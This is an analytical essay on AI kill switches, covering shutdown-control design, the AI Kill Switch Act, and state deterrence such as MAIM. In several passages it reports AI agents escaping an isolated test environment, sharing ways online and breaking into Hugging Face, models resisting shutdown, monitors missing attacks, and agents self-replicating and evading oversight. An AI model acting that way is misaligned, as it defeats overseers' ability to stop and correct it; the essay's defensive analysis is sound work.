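A shutdown control has to guard against both false stops, which the rightful owner does not want, and failed stops, in which the owner's order has no effect. Many measures that prevent one error make the other more likely. For example, moving a company's emergency button from the hallway to a locked cabinet makes it harder to press for intruders, but also for staff who can't find the key.

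One way to test a shutdown control is to ask what happens when an attacker cuts communications, since the attacker may not need a password or key to jam a radio link or bring down a network.

| Control | Error it mainly reduces | What an attacker achieves by cutting communications |
|---|---|---|
| Signed stop command | False stop | The order does not arrive, so the system keeps running |
| Several key-holders who must agree | False stop | They cannot approve or send the order, so the system keeps running |
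| Separate control channel | Failed stop | Nothing, unless the attacker cuts that channel too |
| Permission that lapses | Failed stop | The system stops when the permission expires |
| Revoked credentials | Failed stop | The agent keeps its access or loses it, depending on how other systems check credentials |
| Hardware licence on chips | Failed stop | The chips stop when the licence expires |
| Manual power cut | Failed stop | Nothing if someone on site already knows to act, otherwise a delay |

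### Commands and permissions

A signed command carries a digital signature, which the owner computes from the message with a secret key. The system holds a matching public key that can check signatures but not create them. An intruder who gets into the network cannot forge a stop order without stealing the secret key. The signature must also cover a serial number or the time, because otherwise an attacker could record a genuine order and resend it a month later.

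Signing a stop order does not ensure that it arrives. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a group of the company's own research computers, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A stop order sent only through those computers would have depended on machines the agents controlled. A separate channel, such as a radio link used only for stop orders, avoids this problem but gives intruders another way in, so orders sent over it also need signatures.

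A lapsing permission lets a system run only until the permission expires, so the owner must regularly send a signed message to renew it. The owner can therefore stop a distant system by not sending the next message. An attacker who steals the signing key can keep the system running against the owner's wishes, whereas a stolen key to a stop command would let them cause a false stop. Turning back the system's clock could also keep it running after the permission should have expired.

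The owner also has to decide how long each permission lasts. If it lasts 24 hours and the owner renews it every hour, an attacker has to block communications for at least 23 hours to stop the system, but the owner may also have to wait 24 hours to stop it. If it lasts ten minutes and the owner renews it every minute, the owner waits ten minutes at most, but an attacker may need to block communications for as little as nine. A short permission suits an agent that can do serious damage quickly, if its owner can tolerate frequent false stops.

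### Controls outside the model

Some models have resisted shutdown in tests, so securing the shutdown command does not guarantee that the system will obey it. Owners can rely less on the model's obedience by cutting off what it needs to act or run.

Revoking an agent's credentials leaves the model running but locks it out of files and services. The owner can do this to one agent at a time, so a mistake disrupts less than shutting down everything would. However, an owner can revoke only the credentials it knows about and controls. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet, and closing the agents' own accounts would not have cancelled those.

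Revocation also depends on how other systems check credentials. If a hospital's database checks each one with a central server, an attacker can lock the agent out by cutting the connection to that server. If the database accepts a credential until it expires, the agent keeps its access until then, even if the owner has revoked the credential.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, proposed a similar control for chips in 2024. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes chips that would run only with a valid licence, so an AI system that evaded every software control could still lose its computing power. The group cautioned that existing versions need stronger security and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

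Hardware licences would also concentrate risk in the issuer. An attacker who disabled the issuing service for longer than the licences last would stop every chip that depended on it, regardless of owner. An attacker who stole the issuer's key could keep chips running after the issuer refused to renew their licences.

Someone can cut the power by hand without a network, but they also have to disconnect the batteries and generators, and everything else in the building that uses the same supply will stop. As Axios points out, powerful AI systems run across many computers, so the owner may need people at several sites. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article, describes a hypothetical rogue AI that changes its servers' passwords and locks out its human controllers. The controllers could still cut the power if they knew which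 buildings to go to and the doors did not depend on the same passwords.

### How many key-holders should have to agree

If one person holds the only key, an attacker has to bribe or deceive only that person. An owner can instead give keys to several people and require some of them to agree. Suppose there are five key-holders. An attacker has compromised each of them with probability 0.05, and the owner is unable to reach each of them in time with probability 0.1, all independently. If a shutdown takes k keys, an attacker can cause a false stop by compromising at least k holders. The owner's stop fails if at least 6 − k holders are unreachable. The probabilities are

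P(false stop possible) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from k to 5,

P(failed stop) = Σ C(5, i) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from 6 − k to 5,

where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i people out of five.

| Keys required | False stop possible | Failed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Any 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| Any 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Any 3 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
| Any 4 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

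Requiring three of the five keys instead of one makes a false stop almost 200 times less likely, and the owner can still stop the system more than 99 percent of the time. Requiring all five adds little protection against attackers, and one keyholder on a long flight could prevent a shutdown.

These results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose three key-holders use the same kind of security device, and there is a 2 percent chance that a flaw in it exposes all three keys. If a shutdown takes three keys, the chance that an attacker can cause a false stop rises about 18-fold, from 0.12 to 2.1 percent. Adding key-holders won't help if they use the same kind of device. Giving key-holders different devices and storing the keys in different places would be better.

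Failed stops can also have a common cause. If there is a 5 percent chance that an attacker brings down a phone network that all five people rely on, the chance of a failed stop when three keys are required rises from 0.86 to 5.8 percent. Bribed key-holders can also refuse to approve a genuine shutdown. If they are counted as unreachable, the chance of a failed stop rises from 0.86 to 2.4 percent even when the phone network is working.

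Collecting three approvals may take too long when an agent can do serious damage within a minute. An owner could let any one key-holder pause the system for an hour but require three to approve a longer shutdown. An attacker with one stolen key could then interrupt the system only briefly. Each key should allow only one pause until other key-holders renew the key, because otherwise the attacker could order a new pause every hour.

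### Systems that must keep working

How readily a system should stop depends on what happens when it is off. A research agent that looks for software flaws can stop whenever there is doubt, because its owner loses only a few hours of work. If a system that controls a power grid stops with nothing to take over, the shutdown may cause the harm its owner fears.

Suppose an alarm has a 2 percent chance of being real, and ignoring a real one does 500 units of damage. Ignoring the alarm then does 10 units of damage on average. If stopping the research agent does 1 unit of damage, its owner should stop it. If stopping the grid's system does 50, its owner should keep it running while staff investigate. But if a simpler backup cuts the damage from stopping to 5, the grid's owner should also stop the system at once. A good backup thus reduces the damage from false stops, lets the owner act on weaker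 evidence, and gives an attacker less reason to provoke a shutdown.

The fallback might be a program with fixed rules or an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version may have the flaw that caused the alarm, and a backup in the same data centre will fail in the same power cut. People can also take over if they have equipment they can operate by hand and have practised using it.

Ukraine's electricity companies were able to fall back on manual control in December 2015, when Sandworm opened circuit breakers at three distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. The attackers also disabled devices that carried commands to the substations, so the companies could not close the breakers remotely. Staff went to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. Two months later the companies were still operating with restrictions. Power came back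 quickly because the breakers had manual controls and the companies had enough people who could use them. An operator that gives up both after adopting AI would have to repair its control system before it could restore power.

Accidents are another reason to keep a fallback. ICT Business' *AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country* reports the consultancy Gartner's forecast that misconfigured AI will cause such a shutdown by 2028. Gartner recommends a secure override that only authorised operators can use. The date is speculative, but the override would help whether a mistake or an attack caused the shutdown.

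### The Hugging Face incident and the products now available

OpenAI had several chances to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. It was measuring its models' hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents used an internal store of software packages as a message board, shared ways to get online, and searched other companies' systems for help with their test. OpenAI reports that a security tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June 2026, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. The company took the package store offline on 5 July after agents had compromised it, then resumed testing two days later. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its production server processes. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning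 signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes earlier signs that the company missed. The delay happened mainly because people did not recognise how serious the activity was, so a better stop command would not have prevented it.

OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. Staff currently have 30 minutes to check a serious alert. Automatic shutdown would remove that delay, but it would also let an attacker halt the work by setting off a false alarm, without fooling the staff. OpenAI could reduce this risk by letting software stop only the suspicious job and leaving wider shutdowns to staff.

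OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about future incidents because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from this one.

An automatic shutdown works only if the monitor that triggers it detects the attack. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 attacks simulated for the test. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, 12 only some of the time, and 20 never. Repeated checks could help with the 12 but not with the 20. Separately, the research nonprofit METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which have since been patched.

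Companies can also buy shutdown controls. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs, and MuleSoft claims that the shutdown holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Letting most staff halt only individual agents could limit the damage from false stops. But if any administrator can halt the whole account alone, one stolen password is enough to cause a company-wide outage.

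### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would cover companies that offer others an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing and that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

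The Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, would have 90 days to write rules for these companies. The companies would have to be able to stop a model from processing requests, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down. They would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days.

When writing the rules, the department would have to consider gentler measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one capability, or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. But the bill itself doesn't require anyone to have a backup.

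The department could order a company to act if it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. It would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown, a system that hides its actions from monitoring, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include "loss of control", which the bill defines broadly enough to cover a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. The power could therefore apply to incidents much smaller than the "catastrophic harm" its sponsors emphasise, although any order would have to be proportionate.

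The company would have to comply as soon as practicable and preserve the model's weights and records. It would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and $20 million a day for breaking the emergency provisions.

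The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) claims that the kill switch bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face incident and the suspension of Anthropic's models in June. Both claims are doubtful. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, and OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also questions whether the bill would cover such a case. A lawyer could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but the bill's text does not settle this.

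In June, the government acted after researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. That weakness would not clearly count as a covered incident, so the bill's new emergency power might not have applied. Lieu argues that officials had to improvise with a trade law that gave them no graduated options. The bill would add graduated options for covered incidents, but it would not stop the government from using the trade law again.

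The revenue test could create another gap. If "such technology" means a particular model, a new model would have no revenue from the previous calendar year, so the bill might not cover it in its first year. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions. Open-weight models are a harder problem. Lieu acknowledged in CNBC's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) that the bill as written would not affect them. It would therefore do nothing about a state group that runs its own copy of an open-weight model.

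On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January; otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, and Lieu will hold their fourth-highest post in the House. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that AI legislation will be hard to pass, partly because President Trump resists measures that might hinder the industry. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

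### Whether a central shutdown power creates a new target

Critics argue that attackers would try to use the shutdown capability that the bill requires. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the capability a backdoor that deliberately weakens the availability of AI systems. It warns that this weakness would spread to banks, power grids and water systems as they adopt AI agents.

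The article's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the NSA developed in 1993 to encrypt communications while preserving the government's access to them. A year later, researchers found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The article incorrectly describes this flaw as a way for unauthorised parties to exploit the backdoor. The flaw more closely resembles a shutdown control that fails when its owner uses it than one that an attacker can trigger. The precedent shows that a mandatory control can contain serious mistakes, but it is weak evidence that attackers would take over a shutdown control.

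The sponsors say little about this danger in their published case for the bill. Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that factories, subways and power grids already have kill switches, and that a full shutdown would be a last resort. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares it to brakes that allow a car to go fast. Neither discusses the possibility of an attacker using the switch.

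The bill's design partly addresses this risk. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, Homeland Security would send a shutdown order, and the company would carry it out. The department would have no button for switching off models and no direct access to developers' servers, so an intruder in its network could not shut down a model directly. Companies that run models on their own servers can already switch them off, as Anthropic did in June, so the capability the bill requires would probably add little to what an intruder in their networks could do.

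The power to issue orders would still give attackers new opportunities. Someone could send a company a forged order, and staff might comply before checking it for fear of a $20 million daily fine. Signed orders and a call to a known official would help, but the bill doesn't require either. An attacker could also provoke a genuine order by hijacking an agent and making it act against its operator's instructions in a hospital or a power company. Officials might have to respond before they knew whether the model or an intruder was at fault.

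The department would also hold sensitive information from its inspections and companies' reports. The bill exempts companies' nonpublic submissions from freedom of information laws, but this would not keep out hackers. If a foreign intelligence service stole files describing how a company authorises a shutdown, it could use them to plan a false stop.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was more likely to misuse the shutdown power than to stop an emergency with it, and that companies might meet the official standard and then stop improving. His second point would matter most if the standard tested only whether a company could shut down its model. A company could pass that test with a shutdown control that requires only a single password, even though anyone who stole the password could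 use it too.

Homeland Security could prevent this by requiring companies to protect the shutdown controls and to test them against both errors. As introduced, the bill requires companies to report interference with a lawful shutdown, but it does not clearly require them to report a shutdown that an attacker caused.

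## What happens between states when AI systems become hard to disable

Governments also care whether anyone can stop an AI system in another country. If a foreign cyber weapon gets out of control, they will want its owner to be able to switch it off. If a rival seems close to building an AI system that could dominate everyone else, they may want to stop the project themselves. Dubber and Lazar fear that states will build AI weapons that nobody can disable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the largest AI projects are easy to disable, which provides some safety, and they advise states to keep them that way.

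### Cyber weapons that nobody can recall

Dubber and Lazar expect states to want military AI cyber agents (MAICAs) for coercion and retaliation. A state that can cut off another country's electricity, fuel or water can use the threat to get its way, so they expect states to design these agents to attack essential services. An agent could also serve as a "cyber dead hand", which attacks without further orders if an enemy kills the government or cuts the country off from the internet. They think this would appeal most to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They also expect competition to push states to deploy agents before testing them fully. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the Soviet Union's "dead hand" as a precedent for automating nuclear launch decisions, and think such automation might attract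 weaker states that are falling behind.

Unlike a permission that lapses when its owner goes silent, a dead hand responds to that silence by attacking. An enemy jamming the link or an ordinary network failure could therefore set off an attack that nobody ordered, and the same loss of contact could keep the owner from calling it off.

A model on a single rack of computers is easy to destroy, but Dubber and Lazar worry about an agent that copies itself onto other people's machines, either by design or because it worked out that copies would help it finish its task. The agent could also split a model among machines in several countries and store each part more than once, so that the network could replace lost parts. Unlike a rogue drone, it would not soon run out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar conclude that defenders might never be sure they had found every piece, and that removing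 the agent completely could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

If an AI system has many copies, defenders cannot be confident of finding them all, even if they are very likely to find each one. If they find each copy with probability 0.99, independently, they find all of 10 copies 90 percent of the time, all of 100 copies 37 percent of the time, and all of 1,000 copies about once in 23,000 attempts.

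However, containing an agent is easier than eradicating it, because defenders only have to remove copies faster than the agent makes them, without finding them all at once. Suppose the number of copies grows by 10 percent a day. If defenders remove 20 percent of them each day, 1,000 copies fall to about one after 54 days. If they remove only 5 percent a day, the number doubles about every 16 days.

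Large models are hard to copy quickly. At 1.4 terabytes, Kimi K3 would need 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold it. Few of the machines that an intruder can break into have anything close to that much memory. Splitting the model across distant machines gets around the shortage but slows the model down. If every token has to pass through ten machines and each hop takes 50 milliseconds, a 500-token plan takes more than four minutes. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge such delays but regard them as engineering problems that a well-funded state could solve within a few years. A much smaller model would avoid most of these problems but would be a less capable attacker.

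They also answer the objection that autonomous agents are too fragile to work without supervision. Network traffic follows published formats, so an agent does not have to interpret unclear camera images as a drone does. The worms WannaCry and NotPetya, each a few hundred kilobytes, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017 without adapting. The worms show how vulnerable networks are, but they are weaker evidence for MAICAs, because a state that wants indiscriminate damage can already cause it with a program millions of times smaller than a leading AI model. Published formats also do not prevent deception, as the decoys built by Pasquini and colleagues showed.

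Dubber and Lazar argue that defenders could miss such large files moving between networks, since thieves took hundreds of gigabytes in several well-known breaches, including one at AT&T in 2024, without being detected in time. They add that an agent could leave tiny loading programs on most machines and install the full model only where there are idle chips. Their argument that the copying could go unnoticed is convincing, but a running model also uses electricity and computing time that somebody pays for. A cloud customer would probably notice at the next bill, though the owner of a neglected cluster might not notice for months.

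Their third reply is to people who would rely on an international ban. They argue that cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and that a state cannot prove what it has without revealing the flaws its weapons exploit, which would make the weapons useless. Code also spreads more easily than uranium. ARTEX supports this point, since copies continued to circulate after its developer withdrew it. They also worry that a ban would make defenders complacent. That seems less persuasive, because a government could sign a ban and still pay for better defences.

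No publicly documented state intrusion since Dubber and Lazar wrote in June 2025 clearly meets their definition of a MAICA, though some come closer. People still approved the main steps in GTG-1002, while Taiwan described the attack on its government systems as nearly autonomous. UNC6508 is suspected of using a model on its victims' cloud systems, which is one of the things a dispersed agent would need to do. But the intruders seem to have put the model there themselves, and a victim who found it could delete it.

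The evidence that models could spread on their own is more tentative. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) cites research showing a "potential" for self-replication, including copying out weights, setting up cloud computers and evading oversight. In the real world, an agent would have to do all of these in sequence and then keep the copy running while people tried to remove it. Passing tests of the separate skills is a warning, but it does not show that an agent can complete the whole sequence.

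Generous and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory add that a rogue AI might be impossible to deter, because it would lack the motives that make threats work on governments. Any deterrence would therefore have to work on the state that was about to build it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. A state with sole control of it might learn to locate nuclear submarines or shoot down every incoming missile, and its rivals' nuclear weapons would no longer protect them. If the state lost control of it, the rivals would be in danger too. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop a state from building it, whether they expect the project to succeed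 or fail.

The dangerous step, in their view, is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. In an interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that a company with around 200 human researchers might suddenly have 100,000 AI researchers working 100 times as fast. A lead of a few months could then become too large for anyone to close.

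Hendrycks and colleagues claim that states already deter each other from trying this, because each can sabotage a rival's project before it succeeds. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their example of an escalation ladder runs from spying to war.

| Step | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings |
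| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, quietly spoiling a training run, making chips fail more often |
| Open cyber attack | Disrupting a data centre or its power plant, deleting code |
| Physical attack | Striking a data centre or its power plant |
| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI |

They think states could usually stay on the lower steps. Training a large model is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so its developer may blame a disappointing result on bad luck. Attacks on power or cooling would be more obvious but would not necessarily kill anyone.

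The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM would act before its rival's project was finished. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that MAIM therefore does not depend on attribution. A developer that expects somebody to wreck its project has a reason to hold back even if it could never prove who did it.

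MAIM depends on AI projects remaining easy to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is likely for now, because above-ground data centres cannot withstand hypersonic missiles. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could still recruit insiders or sabotage construction. Rather than rely on cost alone, they want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, since even a rumour of fortification could cause alarm. Their precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missile defences because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first.

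They apply part of this reasoning to computer security. They would protect model weights from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who want to publish them, but not from the most capable states. They argue that protection against a superpower would take years, increase the risk of escalation, and drive away the Chinese researchers who make up more than a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies. People such as Brianna Rosen disagree, and consider the leading companies' current protection against China far too weak.

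MAIM could also encourage the weapons that Dubber and Lazar fear. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop more ways to carry out cyber attacks on AI projects, and an autonomous agent would be an obvious tool for this. A state that expected such an attack might want an agent that could survive it and retaliate.

The two proposals also conflict over electricity. Dubber and Lazar want power companies to divide up their networks and keep manual controls, but MAIM's targets include power plants. If each large data centre were far from any city and had its own power supply, states could protect the public grid while leaving AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues already recommend building data centres in remote places to keep people out of danger.

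### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* reduces the theory to three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the possible saboteur. The first is that China would expect an American superintelligence to take away nearly all its power. The second is that China would then attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months. The third is that the United States would back down to avoid a world war. Delaney estimates the probabilities at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming the earlier claims hold, which gives roughly 25 percent for all three. Raising each estimate by ten points would give 39 percent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 percent.

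Much of the criticism is about where the limit lies. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research would be a usable red line, and that even a vague limit can deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyber attack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

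The analogy is imperfect because attacking a power grid is a single act that a government can decide against, whereas AI research becomes more automated through thousands of ordinary decisions, most of them made by private companies. A government could therefore cross a rival's limit without deciding to. Rendall and colleagues think that the importance of AI coding agents in AI engineering may already be an early stage of a self-reinforcing cycle.

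The speed of the last stage is also disputed. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis, who wrote *Refining MAIM* (2025) for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to react. They reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could set an earlier limit if necessary. An earlier limit would protect better against surprise, but it would also cover more research that threatens nobody.

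Rivals also have to know what the others are doing. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, warns that a state could miss a real breakthrough or mistake normal work for a threat. If real bids for dominance are rare, most alarms could be false. For example, if a rival made such a bid in 2 percent of years, and an intelligence service recognised 90 percent of real bids but also raised a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years, almost three out of four of its alarms would be false.

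Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM would give states a reason to accept inspections. The first point is fair, but a state that has prepared to sabotage its rival can act on a false alarm more easily than one that has not.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the threat would stop a determined state even if it were believable. A state that gives up its project loses the project, which is also roughly what it would lose to sabotage. In symbols, let V be the value of winning the race, s the probability that sabotage succeeds, and c any cost of sabotage beyond losing the project. If giving up is worth nothing, racing is worthwhile as long as

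s < V / (V + c).

If c is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If V is 100 and c is 20, sabotage has to succeed more than 83 percent of the time to deter. If c is 300, perhaps because the two states might end up at war, more than 25 percent is enough. The threat is therefore most likely to deter when sabotage could lead to something much worse than a ruined training run, but that possibility also makes MAIM dangerous.

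Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent every race. Threats can push a rival towards less risky methods, and a rival that spends money on fortifications has less for research. If a rival refuses every inspection and keeps going, other states learn something about its intentions.

The risk of escalation may also deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney note that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyber attack, so China might consider sabotage more dangerous than an American lead. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of an earlier RAND critique, argues that the basic threat is not credible without nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing. But they think it might take that risk if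 the rival's AI were clearly improving itself, just as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the danger, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have seemed absurd in 1930. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), take a middle position. They argue that deterrence and an unrestricted race both raise the risk of escalation, but that deterrence might at least buy time to make AI safe. They expect any such arrangement to be temporary, because better chips and methods will keep making powerful AI easier to build. If a dangerous project eventually needed only a small building, a rival could no longer count on finding it.

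### When one state protects its weights

Suppose state A leads in AI and decides to protect its model weights from theft. It limits how much data can leave its computers, vets its staff and moves the weights to an isolated network. Its rival, state B, notices construction work and finds that its spies are learning less.

B could see this as ordinary defence. A has to worry about many thieves, including B, and nobody can take back stolen weights once a terrorist group has published them. A would have good reason to do the same things even if it did not want to dominate anyone.

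B could also see it as preparation to escape deterrence, because B now knows less about A's progress and can no longer interfere quietly with a training run or keep up by stealing A's weights. Hendrycks and colleagues list the theft of weights under covert sabotage, and a reader who defended MAIM in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article explained that this makes sense because theft narrows the gap between the two states. While B can steal A's best model, it has less to fear from A's lead and less reason to attack. A measure directed only at thieves may therefore still make B more nervous.

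The greatest danger may come before A has finished making its AI systems hard to disable. B can attack now, while an attack is likely to work, or wait until it knows whether A is making a bid for dominance. Suppose that B would lose 100 if A succeeded, that attacking would lose B 10 whatever A intended, and that an attack now works 80 percent of the time. If p is the probability that A is making a bid, B's average loss from attacking now is 10 + 20p. If a later attack works with probability s, B's average loss from waiting is p × (10 + 100(1 − s)), assuming B learns A's intent while it can still attack.

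| Chance that a later attack works | B does better to attack now if p is above |
|---|---|
| 80% | Never |
| 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 14% |

If A does not harden its project, B loses nothing by waiting. If B expects hardening to cut a later attack's chance of success to 20 percent, it has a reason to strike even when its suspicion is only 14 percent. If the risk of war means B would lose 50 by attacking instead of 10, the threshold in the last row rises to 45 percent. These numbers are invented, but the delay before hardening is realistic. The draft standard for the highest security level aims for developers to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, so a rival can already estimate when its access might end.

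A can reduce the problem by choosing measures that stop thieves without protecting the project from everything else.

| Measure | Effect on theft | What B can still do to stop the project |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Makes copying the weights very slow | Disrupt training, power or cooling |
| Two people must approve access to the weights | Stops one bribed employee from copying them | Almost everything it could do before |
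| Claim that the weights contain hidden flaws | Makes thieves afraid to use them | Everything it could do before |
| Network with no outside connection | Blocks most remote theft | Recruit insiders, cut outside power, attack physically |
| Underground site with its own power | Adds little against hackers | Little, apart from recruiting insiders or a very heavy attack |
| Training spread over many sites | Gives thieves more places to try | Disable many sites at once |

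The limit on outgoing data seems the most useful of these. It stops someone from taking terabytes of weights, but a few pages of notes can still get out, so B's spies could learn what the project is for. The claim about hidden flaws, which Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, could be true or a bluff. Making it would take little effort, though it might alarm A's own customers.

An isolated network is one of the best protections against theft, but it also blocks the quietest forms of sabotage, which leaves B with the more violent ones. Delaney therefore advises supporters of MAIM not to aim for the highest security level. He thinks those who would rather see the United States win a race should harden data centres early and learn to train models across many sites. He endorses neither course. The choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence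 safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry better able to withstand attack, which they believe would deter conflict and prevent disruption. They draw on the Cold War, when each side came to have nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike and so no longer had to launch early for fear of losing them.

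The Cold War offers support for both positions because weapons could survive an attack but cities could not. An AI project doesn't clearly belong with either. If it mainly supports the economy and ordinary defence, making it resilient gives rivals less reason to attack and its owner less reason to panic. If it could end its rivals' ability to defend themselves, making it resilient protects what they fear. Frelinger and Mueller's strategy therefore looks better for the computers that run hospitals, banks and existing military systems than for a project that is trying to automate AI research. But the same data centre can do both kinds of work, and B may not be able to tell which it is doing.

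State A could let state B check its AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest having AI systems inspect the code on site and report only whether the project broke an agreed limit. They also mention joint off-switches, without explaining how these would work. If either state could use the switch alone, it would be tempted to stop the other's project without good reason, especially if it was behind. If the switch needed both states' consent, it would fail when it mattered most, because a state making a bid for dominance would refuse. A switch that stopped both projects might work better, since neither state could use it without stopping its own project, but the state that was behind would still lose less by using it.

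### What governments have agreed

Governments have found it easier to make promises about nuclear weapons than about cyber operations. Several nuclear powers have said that humans will make any decision to launch, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of them would keep this promise under pressure. Dubber and Lazar write that attempts to set formal rules for cyber operations have repeatedly failed, though states have made some progress through informal understandings. Nuclear arms control is itself weakening, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

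Inspectors would also find AI much harder to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with two missiles that looked identical from outside when a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, which differed between the two types. No comparable measurement can show what an AI model will do. Researchers can partly examine a model's internal workings, but not well enough to produce evidence that experts on both sides would accept.

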